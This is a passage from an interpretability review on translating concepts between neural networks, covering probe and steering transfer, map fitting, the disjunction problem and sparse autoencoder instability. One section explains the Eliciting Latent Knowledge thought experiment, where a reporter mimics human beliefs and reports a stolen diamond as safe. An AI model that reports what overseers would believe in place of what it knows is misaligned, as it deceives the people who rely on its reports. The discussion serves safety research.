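The table compares this share with the share of above-chance AUROC that probes kept when carried between models. It also gives the share of variance that the forward map explained on the texts containing each concept.

| From → to | Truthfulness: variance | Probe | Steering | Sentiment: variance | Probe | Steering |
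|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 16% | 81% | 64% | 33% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama → Gemma | 26% | 89% | 44% | 47% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen → Llama | 14% | 83% | 54% | 24% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 25% | 88% | 53% | 37% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Llama | 15% | 91% | 62% | 23% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 13% | 89% | 69% | 28% | 91% | 81% |

Probing transferred better than steering in 11 of the 12 cases. Sadeghi and Becker call this only a tendency, because their criteria left most cases undecided. They had decided in advance to count 80% or more as strong sharing and less than 50% as weak. By that rule, Llama and Gemma shared the truthfulness probe but not the steering direction, and in two sentiment cases the models shared both. The other nine cases were inconclusive. All twelve cases also come from the same three models, so a peculiarity of one model affects many of them.

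The two percentages aren't on the same scale either, and the one for probes overstates transfer when AUROC is near its ceiling. When Sadeghi and Becker used the distance between the two classes instead, probing transferred better than steering in 9 of 12 cases. The gap was clearer for a third concept, whether the model was unable to answer a question correctly. Carried probes for this concept kept 89 to 96% of their above-chance AUROC. Carried steering directions had 30 to 79% of the effect of the target model's own directions on how often it declined to answer questions that it was unsure about and would otherwise have got wrong.

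Some of the loss in steering could come from the maps, which explained 48 to 70% of the variance on neutral text and much less on the concept texts. But the fit doesn't predict which directions will work. For truthfulness, the two maps that explained the most variance had the weakest steering effects, and the one that explained the least had the strongest. The two with the weakest effects both map into Gemma, so the cause may be something about Gemma rather than the fit.

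A direction that steered better in the source model also steered better after translation. Sadeghi and Becker carried directions that lay between the noise-adjusted probe and the mean difference. One of these steered sentiment better than the carried mean difference in all six cases, with 79 to 120% of the effect of the target's own mean difference. But each target's own version of that intermediate direction was also stronger than its mean difference, so translation lost about as much of the effect. The carried direction kept 62 to 85% of the effect of the target's own version, compared with 65 to 93% for the mean difference.

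A carried direction can also work even if it doesn't resemble the target model's own, so a low cosine between the two doesn't show that the transfer failed. For sentiment, the mean differences carried into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own, but they had 72% and 70% of its effect. Gemma's mean difference is a poor probe for sentiment, with an AUROC of 0.63, so most of its length probably lies along directions unrelated to sentiment.

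### Rotating words between models

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, asked whether models also agree on how their activations affect their outputs. They treated each word as a concept and calculated the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce it. Let $u_t$ be the vector that a model uses to score word $t$ from its final activation, and let $J$ describe how the final activation changes, on average, when an earlier one changes. A small push $\delta$ at the earlier layer changes the word's score by roughly $u_t^\top J \delta$, so the direction that raises the score fastest is

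$$v_t = J^\top u_t .$$

They call the set of these vectors a model's J-space. Any word in both models' vocabularies gives a matched pair of vectors, so no one has to label texts. Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation to some of these pairs and tested it on other words. Strictly, $v_t$ should follow the probe rule because it comes from a score, but the experiments add it to activations as a steering direction. For a rotation, the probe and steering rules give the same result.

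They tried the method on several kinds of model:

| Receiving model | Concepts used to fit the rotation | Held-out concepts | Result with the rotated vector | With the receiver's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model from another family | 6,000 words | 300 words | Word ranks first in 95.5% of tests | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images | 1,446 words | 12 object classes | Names the new object in 87% | 99% |
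| SDXL, which generates images from text | 6,980 words | 40 object classes | Draws the new object in 55% | 89% |
| Image classifiers | about 585 class names | 120 classes | Log-odds of the class rise by 3.1 | 13.5 |

In the Qwen3-VL test, the researchers subtracted the rotated vector for the object in a photograph, such as a dog, and added the one for a new object, such as an elephant. When they did this in one half of a picture showing two objects of the same kind, Qwen3-VL reported the new object in that half alone in 92% of tests. Rotations fitted on shuffled word pairs had almost no effect.

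The classifiers are the most informative case for the natural abstraction hypothesis because they learned only from images and class numbers, not from text. They also showed the weakest transfer, with rotated vectors having 23% of the effect of the classifiers' own, and 20% when Murphy and Brostow carried vectors from classifiers to language models. Closely related classes shared about two thirds of the increase in the target's score. In 47% of tests, the target had a larger class-specific increase than any of those relatives, compared with 29% expected by chance. As with neighbour scores, the match between image and language models was mostly at the level of broad categories. People also chose the classes from a dictionary-like database of English words, so human concepts influenced the classifiers even without text.

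Shared word statistics explain part of the success with Qwen3-VL. Murphy and Brostow replaced the language model's vectors with GloVe embeddings, which are built from counts of how often words occur near each other. Rotations from GloVe still changed the reported object in 51% of tests. Two models that had learned little more than which words go together could therefore pass many of these tests.

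Similar activations also don't guarantee similar responses. Image models such as DINOv2, which learn without labels or a built-in classifier, had activations that aligned with those of other models, but their J-spaces did not align when Murphy and Brostow attached simple linear classifiers to them. A map that places activations correctly may therefore do little to predict how a model will respond to steering.

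#### Why a rotation is nearly enough

Across language models, SDXL and the classifiers, rotations achieved 81 to 92% of the steering effect of the best linear map. This is surprising because the last-layer representations of two models can differ by any invertible linear map even when their predictions are identical.

Murphy and Brostow point to normalization, which in these models rescales each activation by its length before the next block. Stretching the activations along one axis would make normalization rescale different inputs by different amounts, which no change to the next block's weights could undo. A rotation preserves lengths, so the next block's weights can be changed to compensate exactly. The angles between a model's vectors therefore depend on what it computes, not on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

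This argument applies to one model at a time. It makes comparing angles across models meaningful but doesn't explain why the angles should agree. Murphy and Brostow suggest that the Platonic Representation Hypothesis explains this, but leave the idea for future work. Even if they are right, restricting a noisy fit to rotations reduces the number of pairs needed by only about half.

### What more fitting examples might change

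Murphy and Brostow report three rotations into Qwen3-VL that used different numbers of concepts. The rotated vectors changed the reported object in 58% of tests with 155 object classes, 80% with 512 words from captions, and 87% with 1,446 general words. The kind of word changed along with the number, so these results don't isolate the effect of using more concepts.

Even so, 58% is more than the number of dimensions alone would suggest. The image activations have 1,024 coordinates, and after centring, 155 examples determine a rotation on at most 154 directions. If object vectors pointed in random directions, only about 15% of their squared length would lie in that part of the space. The 58% success rate therefore suggests that object concepts occupy relatively few directions. In another comparison, rotations limited to 300 directions succeeded in 74% of tests, against 87% without the limit.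 But finding those 300 directions used all 1,446 words, so 300 words might not have been enough.

Sadeghi and Becker's design could be used to separate the effect of the map from that of the models by running the same fitting procedure on random subsets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 of their neutral texts, and on a much larger set. If steering kept improving with more texts after probing had levelled off, too few examples would explain some of the missing steering effect. If both had levelled off, more neutral text would not help, and the remaining gap would have to come from the choice of texts, the restriction to affine maps, or a real difference between the models.

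## Maps that fit the examples but mistranslate the concept

All the example counts so far depend on the assumption that a map which fits its sample also translates the concept correctly on other inputs. That assumption can be false even without noise, and testing the map on more inputs of the same kind won't reveal the error.

### A map fitted in daylight

Suppose two image networks each use two numbers to describe a photograph of a horse or a cow. Network A stores how horse-like the outline looks and how dark the picture is. Darkness blurs outlines, which raises the outline score by 2 for both animals. Network B also stores the darkness, but it corrects for this effect, so its other number is $+1$ for a horse and $-1$ for a cow in any light.

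| Photograph | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Horse by day | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ |
| Cow by day | $(-1, 0)$ | $(-1, 0)$ |
| Horse at night | $(3, 1)$ | $(1, 1)$ |
| Cow at night | $(1, 1)$ | $(-1, 1)$ |

The correct map from A to B is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

But someone who fits a map on daylight photographs could equally well get the identity, which leaves both numbers unchanged, because the two maps agree on every daylight pair. For a cow at night, $M$ correctly gives $(-1, 1)$, while the identity gives $(1, 1)$, which is B's activation for a horse at night. The probe for "horse" in A is $(1, -2)$, so it depends on darkness, which never varied in the sample. Example pairs determine a fitted map only on the directions they span.

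Both maps would still have zero error after a million more daylight photographs. One photograph of a cow at night rules out the identity map and, together with the two daylight pairs, determines $M$. AUROC would understate the problem. If all four kinds of photograph are equally common, B's horse probe carried through the identity map still has an AUROC of 0.875, even though it gives a cow at night the same score as a horse by day.

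Real samples usually vary a little in every direction, so more data of the same kind does help eventually. For a least-squares map fitted on $n$ pairs, the variance of the prediction for a new input $x$ is about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1 + \ell(x)\big), \qquad \ell(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the fitted inputs in A. Let darkness vary among the daylight photographs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and let B's horse score have a noise variance of 0.25. Then $\ell$ is 401 for a cow at night. Predicting its horse score with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 10,000 daylight photographs, but only 75 if half of them come from the night. A less extreme mismatch may have affected Sadeghi and Becker's maps, which fitted the concept texts much less well than neutral text.

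### Horse, or horse-or-cow-at-night?

Philosophers of mind have a related puzzle, which Jerry Fodor made famous in the 1980s as the *disjunction problem*. On a simple causal theory, a mental state means whatever causes it. Suppose horses cause a certain state in someone's brain, and so do cows on dark nights. We want to say that the state means "horse" and that the person is mistaken about the cows. But the state's causes fit the meaning "horse or cow on a dark night" just as well, and on that reading the person is never wrong.

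If a sample has no cows at night, the state could mean either "horse" or "horse or cow at night". Adding cows at night shows that they also cause the state, but not whether that response is an error. The disjunction problem is therefore harder than choosing between $M$ and the identity, which took only one more pair. If two networks both respond to cows at night as they do to horses, a map can match their states perfectly on every possible input without determining what either state means.

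The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reviews several replies. One is to count only causes under normal conditions, which excludes a fox seen in bad light, but the state might then mean "dog seen in good light". Another appeals to evolution. If dogs hunt rabbits, and rabbits survive by freezing when certain neurons fire, then the function of those neurons is to detect dogs. Critics answer that detecting anything that looks like a dog would have protected the rabbits equally well.

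Fred Dretske's reply most resembles fitting a map. He argued that a state acquires its meaning during a learning period, when a teacher makes sure it responds to dogs, and that any later response to something else is an error. Fodor objected that a fox that triggers the state just after training would also have triggered it just before training ended. The learner might therefore have learned "dog or fox", and only the teacher's intention favours "dog". Training examples for a map leave the same ambiguity if they include no foxes.

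Fodor proposed that foxes trigger the state only because dogs do. If dogs stopped triggering it, foxes would too, but not the other way round. This *asymmetric dependence* would make "dog" the state's meaning. The proposal has trouble with causes that bypass perception, such as an electrode in the brain, and with kinds that nobody can tell apart. Before chemists could distinguish jadeite from nephrite, anything that stopped one mineral from triggering the thought of jade would have stopped the other too. Philosophers haven't agreed on a solution.

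Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply the problem to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They argue that similar activations show only that two networks organise inputs in similar ways, not what their states represent. They favour Nicholas Shea's view that a state's content depends on how the rest of the system uses it to succeed at a task. If training penalised a network for labelling cows at night as horses, there is reason to treat that response as an error. It is harder to call it an error if the training set contained no cows at night.

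Gröger and colleagues' calibration results concern similarity that arises by chance, which a statistical correction can remove. Landau and Keren also present these results as a practical case of the disjunction problem, but that problem can involve consistent errors. If cows at night trigger a "horse" state every time, no such correction would help.

### Translating a model or simulating a person

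*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case where even very varied examples may not identify the right map. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's.

In one thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond while the camera still showed it in place. The model must have represented the tampering to predict the footage, so its designers train a second component, the *reporter*, to answer questions using the model's internal state. They train it on situations simple enough for people to label with confidence.

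Two different reporters fit these labels. The *direct translator* translates the model's representation of the diamond into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage. As long as the human labels are correct, both reporters have the same training loss. Their answers differ when the tampering is too subtle for a person to notice, because the human simulator then reports that the diamond is safe.

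More labels of the same kind can make the problem worse. If people mislabel 1% of 10,000 videos, a translator that is always right disagrees with 100 labels, while a perfect simulator of those people matches all of them. With 100,000 videos the difference grows to 1,000 labels, so training favours the simulator more strongly.

Christiano and colleagues look for better examples and find a possible failure each time. A person could carry out the tampering and then label the result correctly, knowing what happened. But a reporter might then simulate a very thorough observer, who would catch anything a person could devise and still miss tampering based on physics that people don't understand. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but perhaps not as fast as the model learns it in training. People could adopt the most predictive model of the world available, but it might contain nothing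 that corresponds to "diamond". The example needed to rule out the wrong map may therefore be one that nobody knows how to label, unlike the missing photograph in the daylight example, which anyone could have supplied.

They also consider favouring one kind of reporter over the other. Penalising complexity should help the translator, which needs only a definition of each human concept in the model's terms, while the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But the definitions may grow with the AI model, while the simulator stays the same size. Penalising computation is more promising, because the translator can reuse inferences the model has already made. It could still fail if simulating a person's inferences took little computation. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a later proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A reporter could earn that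 reward by using the model's internal state as a random seed to choose among the answers a person would find plausible.

These counterexamples show that each strategy could fail, but they don't show that it probably would. Christiano and colleagues deliberately reject any method for which they can imagine a failure, and they think it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate.

A linear probe is too simple to simulate a person on its own. But if the network already represents what people would say, as a language model trained on human writing probably does, the probe could track that instead of what is true. If every labelled statement is either true and widely believed or false and widely doubted, a probe for common belief would fit the labels as well as a probe for truth.

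### When one model splits what the other merges

So far, each concept in one model has had a single counterpart in the other, but Christiano and colleagues give an example where this isn't so. A person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The AI model might instead represent what is at each position in space. Turning positions into the person's categories is easy, but knowing that the diamond is "in the vault" doesn't determine its exact position.

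When one network has separate features for concepts that another network combines, a map from the combined feature to the separate ones gives an average that depends on the sample. Suppose network A has separate features for horses and donkeys, and network B has one feature for both. The map from A to B adds A's two features together. For the map from B to A, if 90% of these animals in the sample are horses, least squares translates one unit of B's feature into 0.9 units of "horse" and 0.1 units of "donkey". If the sample has equal numbers of each, it gives 0.5 of each. More data makes either answer more precise, but no translation is correct, because B's feature doesn't distinguish the two animals.

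A broad test can hide this. Suppose half the test photographs show other animals, 45% show horses and 5% show donkeys. If we map A's donkey probe into B, it gives horses and donkeys the same score. Its AUROC for donkeys against everything else is 0.76, but against horses alone it is 0.5.

Sparse autoencoders can split concepts in similar ways. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) cites earlier findings that a larger autoencoder may replace one feature with several more specific ones. A general feature such as "starts with the letter L" can also fail to respond to "lion" because a separate feature for that word responds instead. Matching features one to one would then pair "starts with L" in one autoencoder with a feature in another that has an exception for "lion".

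### Different features from the same network

Paulo and Belrose tested whether sparse autoencoders recover a fixed set of features. They trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, with the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. Each autoencoder had about 32,000 features.

They paired the features one to one to maximise the average cosine, once using the vectors that detect each feature and once using the vectors that each feature adds to the reconstruction. A feature counted as shared if both pairings chose the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. By this standard, the autoencoders shared 42% of their features. Two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Across nine autoencoders for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Many unshared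 features had clear interpretations, so being interpretable doesn't show that a feature would reappear in another run.

Both autoencoders read the same activations, so the correct map between the activation spaces is the identity and their CKA is exactly 1. The differences between the learned features must therefore come from the autoencoders. If two different networks share 30% of their learned features, that could be as much agreement as autoencoders would find between one network and itself. The amount of agreement depends on the autoencoder's design. Autoencoders with ReLU units and a penalty on total feature activity agreed more than the newer TopK kind, which keeps a fixed number of features active.

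Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of what the model uses. Their results don't show whether the network has a unique set of concepts that the autoencoders miss or whether no such set exists.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence that many of the missing features lie in the same part of activation space but along different axes. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, and on average a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. That figure is not directly comparable with the 42% above, because they used a different network and matched features by the added vectors alone. Most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The unstable ones were active less often and tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation.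 Removing the unstable features damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many.

Unstable features from different runs occupied similar subspaces. A set of three features shows how this can happen. Let one run find the three coordinate axes, and let another find the columns of

$$\frac13\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 & 2 \\ 2 & -1 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

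These columns are perpendicular and span the same space, but no column has a cosine above 0.67 with any axis, so at a threshold of 0.7 the runs have no features in common. But the unstable features' subspaces had an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's width, and even unrelated subspaces of that size would overlap considerably. It is therefore doubtful that the runs share axes within a subspace, and the evidence that the subspace itself is special is weaker than it might seem.

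More data doesn't necessarily resolve the ambiguity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) prove that as the amount of data grows, an autoencoder trained on a random fraction of it converges to the same features as one trained on all of it. But they have to assume that training reaches the optimum, and that every optimum has the same features, though possibly in a different order.

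In their experiments, the amount of data needed depended heavily on whether the goal was good reconstruction or matching features. For Gemma-2-2B, they compared autoencoders trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the full version, but only 2% of features met their strict standard for a match. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. Anyone who measured reconstruction alone would conclude that 5 million tokens were enough. The remaining mismatch at 50 million tokens may not come from a lack of data, since Paulo and Belrose found that runs on identical data also disagree.

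### Same readout, different neurons

Similarity scores can also miss differences in how networks organise their neurons. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways to read a matrix of activations. Each row contains all the neurons' responses to one input, which determine what a probe can decode. Each column contains one neuron's responses to all the inputs, which they call encoding. Rotating the activations mixes the columns but leaves CKA unchanged.

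They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, and gave some of them an extra objective that made neurons specialise in particular digits. Both kinds were about 98.5% accurate. CKA similarity to ordinary networks averaged 0.976 whether or not the other network had specialised neurons, but a score that compared the arrangement of neurons fell from 0.958 to 0.502 when it did. In recordings from mouse retina and visual cortex, a well-chosen 5% of the neurons was enough to bring several similarity scores close to their maximum.

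This is strong evidence that a high CKA doesn't show that two networks use the same circuits. It is weaker evidence against translating concepts, since a linear map can undo a rotation no matter how much it mixes the neurons. But on strongly blurred digits, the ordinary networks were 31.8% accurate and the specialised ones 28.2%. The gap is small, and the extra objective might have caused it in some other way. Still, neither the accuracy nor the CKA on clean digits revealed it.

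### Testing a map beyond its sample

A mapping study should hold out entire concepts, not just some inputs for each concept. If the researchers chose the map's settings using sentiment in reviews, good results on new reviews don't show that the map would translate sarcasm or legal terms correctly. The study should include close relatives, such as horses and donkeys, among the held-out concepts and score each one separately. For learned features, it should also train the autoencoder twice on one network to measure how much agreement is possible when there is nothing to translate.

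A test of the map should then change something that stayed constant in the fitting sample, such as the language, the length of the texts or the lighting. $\ell(x)$ helps to choose these inputs, and it can be computed from the source model's activations without labels or further pairs. In the daylight example, it is 1 for a cow in typical daylight and 401 for a cow at night, which is a clear warning before anyone tests the map. A low value does not guarantee that the map will work, because the relation between the models may be nonlinear.

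Causal tests show whether the target model uses what the map produces, which is closer to Shea's account of content than a similarity score is. But they must also check for side effects. In the daylight example, the direction from cow to horse at a fixed darkness is $(2, 0)$ in network A, and both maps translate it correctly, so steering towards "horse" would succeed with either. The direction from day to night for the same animal is $(2, 1)$. The correct map turns this into $(0, 1)$, which changes only the darkness. The identity map leaves it as $(2, 1)$, so steering towards "night" would also turn B's cow into a horse.

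Steering also can't separate truth from common belief without the right inputs, because pushing a model along either direction might make it label a false statement as true. Testing on popular misconceptions would help, since a probe for truth and a probe for belief should give different results on them. This works only when someone knows the correct answer, and Christiano and colleagues are concerned with cases where nobody does.
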